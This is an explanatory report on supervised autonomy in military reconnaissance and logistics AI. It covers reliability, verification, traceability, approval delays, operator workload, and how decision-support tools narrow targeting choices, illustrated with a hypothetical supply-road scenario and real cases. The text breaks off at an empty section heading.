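# Reliability, verification and after-the-fact records in autonomous military reconnaissance and logistics

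## What are autonomous reconnaissance and logistics systems, and what is supervised autonomy?

Autonomous reconnaissance and logistics systems are military systems that use software to do part of the work of observing an area, or of planning and moving supplies, without a person directing each step. Examples include a drone that chooses its own flight path over a road, a program that sorts satellite images, and a program that works out which depot should send fuel to which unit. Many carry no weapon, but people and other machines act on what they report. Armed forces often run them under supervised autonomy, in which the system carries out a function within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene, but does not approve each action.

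Reconnaissance falls under intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). NATO's explainer *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, updated in July 2025, defines surveillance as persistent monitoring of a target and reconnaissance as gathering information to answer a specific military question. Analysts combine the results of both with other information to produce intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023), the main US doctrine on the subject, describes logistics as planning, executing and assessing the movement and support of forces.

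In an invented example, the supply road, a reconnaissance system helps a logistics system choose a route. A unit at the front needs fuel, and two roads lead to it, a short one through a valley and a longer one along a ridge. A drone flies over the valley road, its onboard software picks out vehicles in the video, and it sends short reports to a driverless truck, which uses them to choose its route. A supervisor at the depot follows both machines on a screen and can stop the truck or send it the other way. But hills and jamming interrupt the radio, so nobody can reach the truck for minutes at a time.

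### The ISR cycle and the work of logistics

ISR has five steps: tasking, collection, processing, interpretation and dissemination. Armed forces name and group these steps differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) calls the fourth step exploitation, NATO's *AJP-2* treats interpretation as the last part of processing, and the US Air Force's *Intelligence* groups processing and exploitation with collection and puts analysis after them. The steps don't always happen in order. According to the UK publication, staff may use them in sequence, all at once or individually, depending on what the commander needs.

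Tasking is deciding what to look at and with which sensor. Software can shorten the paperwork. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth, speaking as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for maps and imagery, said that the time to create a collection request had fallen from 60 minutes to five in tests during military exercises. Collection is the gathering of information by people or sensors. A drone's software can re-aim the camera when something of interest comes into view. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) listed this among the uses of autonomy where speed is useful.

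Processing turns raw data into something usable. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the different systems lumped together as military AI, describes an audio tool from the company Primer. According to the company, the tool filters out music and interference, isolates Russian speech and translates it into English. Interpretation means working out what the data show. In 2023, the British doctrine listed as a future use software that notices when traffic differs sharply from its usual level and alerts an analyst that the change may be linked to an explosion on a main supply route. By May 2025, Whitworth was describing an agency that used AI to help sift millions of detections a day.

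Dissemination gets the result to whoever needs it. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that in June 2025 NGA was circulating intelligence products up to the highest levels of the US government. Software had made these products and sent them out with no person involved.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list seven core logistics functions: deployment and distribution, supply, maintenance, logistics services, contract support, engineering and health services. Four kinds of work recur across these functions, and software can take on a task in each kind.

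- Forecasting estimates what a unit will use before it asks. A program can project next week's fuel demand from past consumption and planned movements. The US Army (2025) opened the winter issue of its sustainment bulletin with an article that calls predictive logistics "the way of the future".
- Allocation decides who gets what when there is too little. In 2015 the US Air Force proposed software that would draw together separate logistics databases and optimise the flow of parts, fuel and expendables.
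- Movement gets the goods there, by a driverless truck for instance.
- Maintenance keeps equipment working. Wood and colleagues describe how software can combine engine temperatures, loads on the airframe and exposure to weather with old maintenance logs and the manufacturer's specifications, so that mechanics can replace a part before it breaks.

These tasks leave people very different amounts of time to catch a mistake. A bad fuel forecast may take days to cause a shortage, and a quartermaster can correct it by telephone. When a truck turns onto the wrong road, people have at most a minute to intervene before it is committed to that route.

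### Autonomy belongs to functions

A machine can have a great deal of freedom in one function and none in another, so there is no single answer to whether a truck, for example, is autonomous. The US Air Force gave a clear example in 2015. The F-16 fighter has a system that detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, recovers the aircraft and returns control to the pilot with wings level. The pilot has no part in that decision, yet the F-16 as a whole is not generally considered an autonomous aircraft.

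Annett and Giordano (2025), both at the US National Defense University, start from this point in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They want anyone who uses the word "autonomous" to state which functions are autonomous and which are not, how far the autonomy extends, and how its limits will work in practice. Autonomy is also increasingly sold by function. Ukrainian firms are developing standalone software for perception, target recognition or navigation that fits a range of platforms, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone may thus gain one autonomous function while its other functions stay under manual control.

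Three terms describe how much control a person has over a given function. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval, so the truck proposes the valley road and stays parked until the supervisor agrees. With a human on the loop, which is called supervised autonomy, the system acts unless someone stops it, so the truck sets off and the supervisor can call it back. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the function runs.

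On the supply road, one form of control can easily turn into another. When the radio fails, the truck's supervisor is out of the loop, whatever the manual calls the arrangement, and the truck needs a rule for what to do without contact: stop, turn back, or carry on within its last orders. Some designers plan for this. Wood and colleagues describe weapons in which autonomy switches on only when the link to the operator breaks, so that jamming does not end the mission.

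A supervisor can also lose track of what the automation is doing while the radio is working perfectly. Human-factors researchers describe such an operator as "out of the loop". Operators in this state notice faults late and need more time to diagnose them. According to the US Air Force, vigilance can decline as little as 30 minutes into a monitoring task. The power to intervene is therefore useful only to the extent that the supervisor understands the situation when intervention is needed.

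### Five levels, and what the person does at each

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how the human role changes between a program that only recommends and a machine that runs by itself. At first the operator decides. As the software takes over filtering and ranking, the operator becomes a supervisor who keeps formal authority but has less time to think and works from information the software has already narrowed. With further autonomy, human authority shifts to the people who design the system and authorise its use. The paper's second part, dated 27 April, divides this progression into five levels.

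| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in data-driven output | Interpret and validate the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority, with structured reliance on the system | Fewer options in view, bias at an early stage | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
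| 3. Supervisory | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring, with machine-driven action becoming normal | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions by itself within defined missions | Exercises authority upstream, in design and authorisation | Responsibility spreads across the system's life cycle | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
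| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself across complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Gaps in attribution, escalation, unclear command | Impose institutional control, validation before deployment and doctrinal limits |

Supervised autonomy is level 3. The supply-road truck operates at this level while its radio works. When the radio stops working, the truck moves towards level 4, because the only human decisions still in force are those made before departure.

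Level 2 deserves more attention than its name suggests, because the person is fully in the loop and approves every decision but chooses among options that software has already ranked. Annett and Giordano write that early decision-support systems in ISR have narrowed the options people saw before any human review began, but they name no particular deployment. They also call the effects on operators' thinking measurable but give no measurements. The table is best read as a scheme for locating problems, supported by argument. Consistent with their 2025 advice, it also works better for functions than for whole machines, since the same truck may be at level 1 for forecasting its fuel use and at level 3 for choosing its route.

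In 2025, Annett and Giordano proposed tying a function's degree of autonomy to the phase of the mission, the complexity of the operation and the ethical stakes, as part of a command model they call Synthesized Command. Systems that aggregate intelligence or classify sensor data could have more latitude, while designating and engaging a target would need immediate human evaluation and approval.

The argument for that line is based on consequences. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence-processing system and a target-nominating system may make the same mistakes, equally often and equally badly, and that the difference in harm comes from how people use the output. So the extra latitude depends on somebody examining the classification before it leads to anything irreversible, not on sensor classification being easier to get right or needing a lower standard of evidence. On the supply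 road, there may be nobody to examine it. The drone's software labels a shape as a wreck or a moving vehicle, the truck acts on the label, and the supervisor may see neither until the radio comes back.

### Reliability, verifiability and post-action traceability

If nobody approves each step, confidence in the system has to rest on something else, and three properties are the usual candidates. People confuse each one with a similar property.

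Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. In symbols, if T is the time until the first failure, the reliability over a mission of length t in conditions c is R(t | c) = P(T > t | c). A reliability figure is meaningful only when given with its operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, sensors, communications and enemy activity for which the claim is meant to hold.

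Average accuracy, by contrast, is the share of correct answers over a test set, so it depends on the mix of conditions in that set. Suppose the drone's software classifies 98% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 60% in dust, and nine-tenths of the test images show clear air and the rest show dust. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 94%. If errors are independent, the chance of classifying ten vehicles in a row correctly would be about 55% based on that average, but it is actually about 82% in clear air and 0.6% in dust. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If the drone is only checking whether the truck's road is blocked, one mislabelled car may not matter.

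The US Air Force said in 2015 that how far an operator should trust a system depends on how well it performs a particular task in a particular situation, as well as on its overall reliability. It added that much automation had been brittle, working well in the situations its designers foresaw and needing human help outside them. Whitworth reported that NGA's image-analysis programme, Maven, had improved the latency of its models by 80% in a year. That improvement does not show how reliable the models are in a particular situation, such as how often a detection is wrong in dust.

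Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can check a claim about a system. A buyer with access to the software, the specification or a faithful test rig can check the claim that a truck never enters a road marked closed on its current map, but almost no one could check the claim that the truck is safe. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the real need. Suppose a specification requires a truck to stop for any object taller than half a metre. If the truck passes every test of that rule but then halts for each bush on an exposed stretch of valley road, engineers have verified the truck against the wrong specification.

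In August 2024 NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence, to give users more than the developer's word to rely on. The scheme included criteria for a "model card", a structured description of a model. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them in use in its own Maven programme. How much assurance accreditation adds depends on how independent the accrediting office is from the people who built the model.

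Post-action traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, what a system did, on what inputs, in which version and under whose authority. Development traceability is the documentation of the data, design choices and tests used to build the system. A model card is part of this development documentation and does not record what the system does in operation. For post-action traceability, Annett and Giordano proposed in 2025 a continuous archive of the system's actions, the sequence of its decisions and operators' inputs, for use in after-action analysis and legal review.

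Even a complete record does not explain why a system acted as it did. NGA labels its machine-made products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and includes a matrix showing whether software handled the image interpretation, the dissemination or both. A commander can see which step no person touched and ask further questions, but the label does not show why the software mistook a shadow for a tank. Similarly, the truck's log may show that at 06:14 it chose the valley road because the drone had reported no vehicles, but not why the drone found none. The log may not even show what was on the road. Annett and Giordano warn that when outcomes are reported through the same data systems that informed the decision, people infer those outcomes instead of observing them.

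### Three failures on the supply road

The drone's software is specified to find at least 90% of vehicles across an agreed set of test images. An outside laboratory has repeated the test and confirmed the result, and the drone logs every frame. One morning, dust hangs over the valley and the software misses four in ten parked vehicles. The verified claim is still true because it covered the whole test set, and the log accurately records the software's false reports that the road is clear. The unit lacked a figure for the software's reliability in dust over the length of a mission. With that figure, the supervisor would have sent the truck along the ridge.

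Another fault is in the truck's planner. The supplier promises that the planner will ignore any report more than twenty minutes old, but it measures age from when the report arrives, not from when the drone saw the road. After a long radio gap, a backlog of old reports arrives at once and the planner treats them as new. This does harm only if the road has changed in the meantime, which never happened in two hundred trial runs. The truck's measured reliability is therefore excellent, and the trials are good evidence that failures are rare. A log would expose the error, but only after the truck had driven into a blockage. An outside engineer with access to the code could check that one promise and find the error before the truck left.

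Finally, the truck drives down a road that headquarters closed the night before, and civilians are hurt. The closure may never have reached the truck, the supervisor may have manually lifted it, with or without authority, or a technician may have loaded the previous day's map. A high reliability figure is consistent with all three explanations, because it allows for some failures and does not identify their causes. A verified planner is also consistent with all three, because it would follow whatever map and orders it had. Only a record of the map version, the messages received and the commands given, with times and names, can distinguish a lost message from a human decision, and without it the unit does not know what to repair or whom to question.

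## Why does speed push these systems toward supervised autonomy?

When officials say they need autonomy for speed, they may mean that sensors produce more data than analysts can read, that information goes out of date, that radio links fail, or that there are too few operators for the number of vehicles. These problems call for different remedies, only some of which involve giving up human approval.

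### Four pressures

NGA expects the volume of data it receives to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, its director, Bredenkamp (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in April. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites, added more than 200 of them in two years, according to its director, Scolese (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*. NGA's software already produces millions of detections a day. If an analyst needed ten seconds for each one, one million would take about 350 people an eight-hour shift. Software therefore has to choose what people look at, and Wood and colleagues call automated processing increasingly unavoidable at this scale. Even if an analyst approves every report that leaves the agency, nobody approves the software's choice to leave an image out of the queue, so for that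 function the analyst is on the loop at best.

High volume creates a problem of throughput, or how much work gets done in a day, while information that expires creates a problem of latency, or how long one item takes to get from the sensor to its user. After 2001 the NRO ran a programme called Red Dot, which combined intercepted signals with satellite images to locate probable roadside bombs in near-real time so that troops could avoid the area. Scolese says it saved countless lives, though he gives no figures. The software supplied the warning quickly, and people still chose the road. Missile defence leaves no time for such a choice, because a response that waited for approval would come too late. *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations* (Schaffner, 2016), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, draws on earlier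 work by Scharre and Horowitz to argue that the only on-the-loop systems then in demonstrated military use defended bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets.

Jamming can cut off the human operator even when there is time to ask for a decision. The best-known figures come from Ukraine, where, according to CSIS, drones that can navigate by themselves hit their targets in about 70 to 80% of attempts, against 10 to 20% for drones that depend on a steady link and a skilled pilot. CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, and the figures concern strikes, not supply runs. Still, any vehicle that can navigate by itself has the same advantage, because it doesn't have to stop when the link fails.

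The shortage of operators would remain even with perfect radio. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) cites a member of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit who said that training a new pilot to a basic level takes at least three months. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The two figures probably don't describe the same level of skill, but they show that autonomy helps by letting less experienced people do the job. It also lets one person supervise several vehicles.

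### A delay budget for the supply road

A delay budget lists the steps between an observation and the action that depends on it, with the time each step takes. It shows whether the person is the slowest step. All the figures in this budget for the supply road are invented.

The truck is parked three minutes' drive from the fork where the valley and ridge roads divide. The drone takes one minute to process its video and one minute to send a report. The supervisor takes six minutes to read the report and approve a route, which brings the total to 11 minutes with the drive to the fork. A report that the valley road is clear stays useful for eight minutes, because after that another vehicle may well have driven onto the road.

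Removing the approval step keeps a report from arriving out of date only when the total delay is longer than the report's useful life and the delay without approval is not. Otherwise, the report either arrives in time even with approval or is out of date even without it.

| Situation | Delay with approval | Delay without approval | Useful life of the report | Does removing approval help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
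| All links work, and the drone reports a clear road | 11 min | 5 min | 8 min | Yes |
| The depot is out of contact for 20 minutes, but the drone can reach the truck | 31 min | 5 min | 8 min | Yes |
| Nobody can reach the truck for 20 minutes | 31 min | 25 min | 8 min | No, the radio gap alone is too long |
| All links work, and the drone reports a collapsed bridge | 11 min | 5 min | Several days | No, there is time for approval |

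Removing the approval requirement saves the most time when only the depot is out of contact, because the truck no longer has to wait for the supervisor to reconnect. But the supervisor cannot supervise the truck during those 20 minutes, so the unit gains this speed by going beyond supervised autonomy. When nobody can reach the truck, a relay aircraft would help, but changing who gives approval would not.

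Even when all the links work, the delay can be shortened without removing approval. Suppose the supervisor spends five of the six minutes dealing with other trucks. A second supervisor, or an alarm that moves urgent requests to the top of the list, would cut the total delay to six minutes. In 2025 Whitworth described a saving of 55 minutes on each NGA collection request. It came from a simpler user interface, so the delay had been in writing the request rather than in approving it.

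The budget is based only on how fresh the report is. A truck parked in the open is also a target, and a commander might want to eliminate those six minutes for that reason alone.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people control robots estimate the number of vehicles per operator, known as fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

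Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend each time it needs help. If a truck can drive alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can use those nine minutes to help nine other trucks. Fan-out, the number of trucks one operator can handle, is then 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

The formula assumes that the trucks need help one at a time. With ten trucks, the operator is busy every minute of the shift, so any irregularity produces a queue. Jamming is likely to cause the worst queues because it affects many trucks at once. If all ten need help at the same time, the last waits nine minutes and the average wait is four and a half. That wait belongs in the delay budget, where it looks like slow approval even though each decision takes the operator only a minute.

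The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what a particular truck was doing. If that takes another 30 seconds, interaction time rises to 90 seconds and fan-out falls to seven. It doesn't account for the operator's fading attention either, or for whether the operator's answers are right.

Neglect time also depends on operating conditions. If dust makes the truck need help every four minutes instead of every nine, one person can handle only five trucks. A unit that based its staffing on clear weather will then have half of its trucks waiting. It can avoid this by planning for the neglect time it expects in bad conditions, though it will then have more operators than it needs on good days.

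Scolese expects the NRO's satellite constellation to outgrow what its human operators can effectively manage, and concludes that the agency has to build more autonomy into its operations.

### Which collection systems need fewer people?

A shortage of people doesn't make a system suitable for running with fewer of them. Schaffner proposed two traits that do.

A fixed antenna that records the same frequencies day and night needs almost no feedback while it is collecting, but a drone needs a great deal, because it moves and because what its video shows may change what it should look at next. Somebody has to interpret the video as it arrives so that the drone collects the right thing.

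The other trait is a high understanding-to-data ratio, or UDR, which Schaffner modelled on the signal-to-noise ratio that engineers use for antennas. The ratio is high when a small amount of specific data does much to answer the question. This happens when people have defined a few questions in advance and the system works in one narrow setting. In missile defence, a few radar echoes are enough to justify a launch because the setting leaves few other explanations for them. The ratio is low for a drone that films different parts of the world to provide general awareness, because its operators can't list beforehand everything they might need to notice.

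Schaffner concedes that good measures of understanding are scarce, so UDR can help to compare two operations but can't set a threshold for automating one. He also wrote that AI would be unable to make sense of human activity in open-ended settings for the foreseeable future. That forecast is now dated, since NGA runs computer vision over images before its analysts open them. However, the software finds objects and leaves much of the interpretation to analysts, which is roughly the division of labour his criterion would suggest.

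Schaffner's main conclusion is that a collection system with fewer people in the process adapts less well to new events and gives an armed force less understanding of the situation. He therefore advises designers who want more autonomy to narrow the question and the setting first, even if this means separate systems for separate purposes. He adds that partial automation has its own dangers, and that designers will have to work harder to keep operators aware of what the automated part is doing.

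This complicates the speed argument, because the systems under most time pressure are often mobile ones whose tasks keep changing, and by Schaffner's first trait these most need people. Software can reasonably take on the narrow question of whether a vehicle is standing on a given stretch of the supply road. Whether the road is safe is a much broader question, covering mines, ambushes and the state of the surface. The drone checks only for a vehicle, but the truck then proceeds as if the road had been found safe.

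### Where armed forces and civil agencies use autonomy now

NGA has gone furthest in automating intelligence production. Its machine-generated products, in circulation by June 2025, leave image interpretation, dissemination or both to software. Software also fills in the label on each product, an NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense. People train the models, and Whitworth said people also need to double-check the output, especially for targeting, warning and safety of navigation. That is hard to reconcile with a label telling readers that no human hand has touched the product. Whitworth did not say how many products carry the label, and NGA would not release the template.

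Much of the agency's work is more cautious. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, described the routine in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Computer vision helps an analyst decide which images to open, and the analyst interprets them. The analyst's observations then go back into the system as data for later work.

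Satellites that re-aim their own sensors have much less time to spare. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the timing for a small civil satellite. At a height of 500 kilometres it travels about 7.5 kilometres a second, so a camera that looks 40 to 50 degrees ahead sees a place 60 to 90 seconds before the satellite passes over it. In that time the satellite has to take a picture, move it to the processor, look for clouds, choose where to point, swing the camera back and take the picture that scientists want. Because the swing is slow, it can begin before the analysis ends. Copying the image out of the camera can take minutes in normal operation, and before the flight it was also among the slowest steps in the plan.

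The satellite did all this in orbit in July 2025, in under 90 seconds and without human involvement, according to *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) by JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the test. Its autonomous task was to avoid clouds by cancelling the picture if they covered the ground. People had developed the cloud detector beforehand, and the tests of searching for storms, fires and volcanic eruptions were still to come. Chien and colleagues note that Japan's space agency already uses the same method routinely on its GOSAT-2 satellite.

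This is a good case for autonomy by Schaffner's standards, except for mobility. The question is narrow, a person would hardly have time to approve anything, and a mistake usually loses only one picture. In military reconnaissance a mistake could be more serious, because a satellite that wrongly detects cloud over a road misses its chance to photograph the road, and nobody will know what the picture would have shown.

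One practical limit is that sensors agile enough for this work are rare, as *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) points out. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) says that satellites doing this work normally plan only within the area their forward view covers, and it tests whether data from satellites in much higher orbits can extend that view. On the military side, Scolese said in May 2026 that the NRO was expanding onboard processing and the detection of fleeting objects, but he did not say how many of its satellites can choose their own targets.

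People still drive most of Ukraine's supply robots by remote control, despite jamming and a shortage of personnel. According to Goncharuk, nearly 47% of Ukrainian ground-robot missions deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. Units avoid using the robots in daylight because enemy drones easily spot and destroy them. If the radio or satellite-navigation signal fails, a robot can stop, possibly with a wounded soldier on board. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has an interest in presenting remote control as having no future. But CSIS describes the technology similarly. It found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground, and that people remotely operated the machines in the first fully unmanned Ukrainian attack, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

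The contrast with aerial drones suggests that need alone doesn't produce autonomy. A drone can fly over ditches, rubble and mud that a ground robot has to recognise and avoid. CSIS likewise expects the move from air to ground to bring harder technical and environmental problems.

Some measurements for cargo aircraft come from civil drones. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) followed test flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. At the higher levels of autonomy, the aircraft's software controls the flight and carries out contingency plans, while certified pilots track the aircraft and watch for hazards. With more autonomy, the drones stayed up longer and kept closer to their planned route, but they flew more slowly and less efficiently. The pilots' awareness of the situation hardly changed. The results are preliminary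 because the study had few highly autonomous flights and a small group of similar pilots, but they suggest that automating a pilot's tasks does not necessarily make a delivery faster.

### The case against haste

An approval step slows down mistakes as well as correct decisions. If a system acts on a wrong input r times a minute, and people take t minutes to notice, it will have made about r × t wrong decisions before they step in. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the depot sends a truck into the valley every two minutes because the drone keeps reporting a clear road. After 20 minutes, the supervisor realises that dust has been hiding vehicles from the software, but ten trucks have already gone. If each departure had needed its own six-minute approval, only three would have gone.

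The approvals would have limited the damage without finding the error. To find it, the supervisor would have needed information that the software had missed or ignored, such as the dust visible in the video. A supervisor who sees only the message the truck received adds delay and very little checking. This is a reason to give the supervisor an independent source of information rather than keep approval as a formality.

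Colonel Patrick Sullivan warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk" in his foreword to the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), a journal issue from the US Military Academy at West Point. He gives no case to support the warning. The risk in a given system depends on how often the system is wrong, which takes trials to measure, and on how quickly someone would notice its errors.

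The people with the least time to check intelligence may receive the kind that is hardest to check. Scolese said that the NRO gives analysts tools to trace data to its source and investigate anomalies, while troops receive fused intelligence, combined from several sources, in near-real time. In the same speech, he used data fusion as his example of output that people can't always verify immediately, partly because an adversary may have disguised what the sensors measured.

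Whitworth described Army leaders who want units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. He also described a targeting cell of 20 people. If the 20 shared those decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. That is enough to look at an image, but probably not to find out where a report came from.

Automation can speed up work without making it less accurate. According to Whitworth, software that sorts maritime safety messages cut processing and preparation time by about 65% and data-entry errors by 35%. These are the agency's own figures, and sorting routine messages is the kind of narrow task that Schaffner thought suitable for automation.

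Many other tasks leave time for review. In 2025 NGA used automated tools to produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, with each map taking 20 minutes. Reviewing every map for another 20 minutes would take 2,500 hours, or a little over six weeks for ten people working full time. A map can stay in use for months or years, so few would go out of date during the review. An agency might still reasonably decide to check only a sample to save labour.

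The supply unit also has work that someone can check without making the truck late, such as next week's fuel forecast, the truck's service date and the report of the collapsed bridge. If the unit has too few people to check everything, it can schedule those reviews for quiet hours and keep a supervisor free for the reports that expire in eight minutes.

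## Can reconnaissance and logistics be kept apart from decisions to use force?

People usually argue that reconnaissance and logistics systems can be given more freedom than weapons because these systems don't attack anyone and people can correct their errors in time. Both reasons hold for a fuel forecast that a quartermaster reads on Monday and acts on by Friday. They are much weaker for a vehicle label that ends up on a target list, and a developer often can't tell in advance how people will use a label.

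### One wrong label, from the drone to the commander

Suppose the drone on the supply road films a farmer's water tanker parked near the valley road. Its software scores the tanker as 55% "rocket launcher" and 45% "lorry", so it reports a rocket launcher. That report can reach a commander in four steps.

| Step | What happens to the label | What drops out | Check that could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
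| Sensor | The software reports a rocket launcher | The 45% score for "lorry" | An analyst looks at the video |
| Map | A launcher symbol appears on the map that all units share | The video and the 55% score | Someone compares the symbol with a second sensor or with records of civilian sites |
| Target list | Planning software picks out launchers within range of the road and ranks them | The time of the sighting | A targeting specialist returns to the video and requests a new picture |
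| Commander's choice | The commander sees a short list and approves a strike on the tanker | Options that are not targets, such as waiting | The commander or a lawyer asks for the evidence behind the symbol |

The last three checks protect better when each reviewer uses separate evidence. If each check catches 80% of wrong labels and the evidence is separate, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get through, or 8 in every 1,000. But if all three reviewers look at the same symbol on the same map, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. In the worst case, the second and third reviews catch nothing the first missed, and 200 in every 1,000 get through.

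Corrections can also fail to reach every record. An analyst may notice an hour later that the vehicle is a tanker and fix the label in the video archive, but the map will still show a launcher unless somebody has linked the two records.

When nobody is planning a strike, the same mistake sends the truck along the ridge road and delays it by half an hour.

### How decision support narrows the options

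A decision-support system is software that filters, ranks or recommends, leaving the formal decision to a person. Wood and colleagues trace such systems back to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. They can turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action.

Suppose that drones report 400 possible launchers in a day. The software discards every report with a score below 50%, which leaves 120, and shows the commander the five it ranks highest. She can examine those five and may notice that one is a water tanker, but she won't see a real launcher that scored 49%. If the software ranks reports higher for being close to the road and ignores the age of the sighting, a launcher that drove away yesterday can rank first. And if the software ranks only targets, it won't show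 her the option of looking again in an hour.

Users also set their own filters. Palantir, a US software company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that combines data from satellites, radar and other sources. The company says users can define rules that trigger automatic notifications. An officer who sets an alert for launchers within 20 kilometres decides, perhaps weeks ahead, what a colleague on the night shift will notice.

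Wood and colleagues list several ways such systems can distort judgement. How a choice is framed can change what people choose, and people may trust the machine too readily or prefer acting to waiting.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting and command, combines many of these steps. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which Maven identified potential targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. That was slow, but each transfer gave a person a chance to question the detection.

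War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* contrasts a fire-and-forget missile, which carries out a decision a human has already made, with AI in targeting, which produces a result faster than anyone can question it. This somewhat overstates the difference, because staff officers have always cut long lists to short ones, and a tired officer's reasons can be as hard to recover as the basis for a program's output. An engineer can at least rerun a program with a different threshold to see what it left out. But one badly chosen threshold affects every list the program makes, and when lists take minutes to prepare, the program may make many before anyone notices.

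### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

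A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the scope of the official's assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. If approving a strike is critical and labelling a vehicle is not, the strike on the water tanker had a human in the loop because the commander approved it.

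The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous. In the doctrine's account of current practice, the human starts the action and doesn't merely approve it. The usual sense is broader and includes a human who only approves targets that software nominates by itself.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever automated tools they use. One expected benefit is that AI will compare data from several platforms to corroborate a finding. That would help with the tanker if a second drone had filmed it independently, but if the second platform had merely copied the first drone's label, one mistake would look like two sightings.

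Witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress raised the same problem of formal approval on 16 September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony covered by Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a faster kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before the strike.

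Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. All three questions apply equally to a drone that only labels vehicles and one that carries a missile.

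Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Mysyshyn's argument is compatible with that statement, because she is concerned with how much of the decision is left for the human to make. Records of how often commanders rejected nominations, and why, would be better evidence of control than the existence of a button for them to press.

### Kabul, 2021

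A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified the target. Just Security's *Death by Drones* describes the strike as part of a history of such errors by US forces. It attributes them to outdated or poorly supported intelligence and to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

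Confirmation bias limits how much extra human attention can help. An analyst who has already decided that a driver is a threat may see only more apparent proof in further hours of video, much as the launcher symbol influences how later reviewers see the tanker.

The strike led the Biden administration to build up Pentagon teams responsible for preventing civilian harm. The presence or absence of those teams is relevant to what happened at Minab.

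### Minab, 2026

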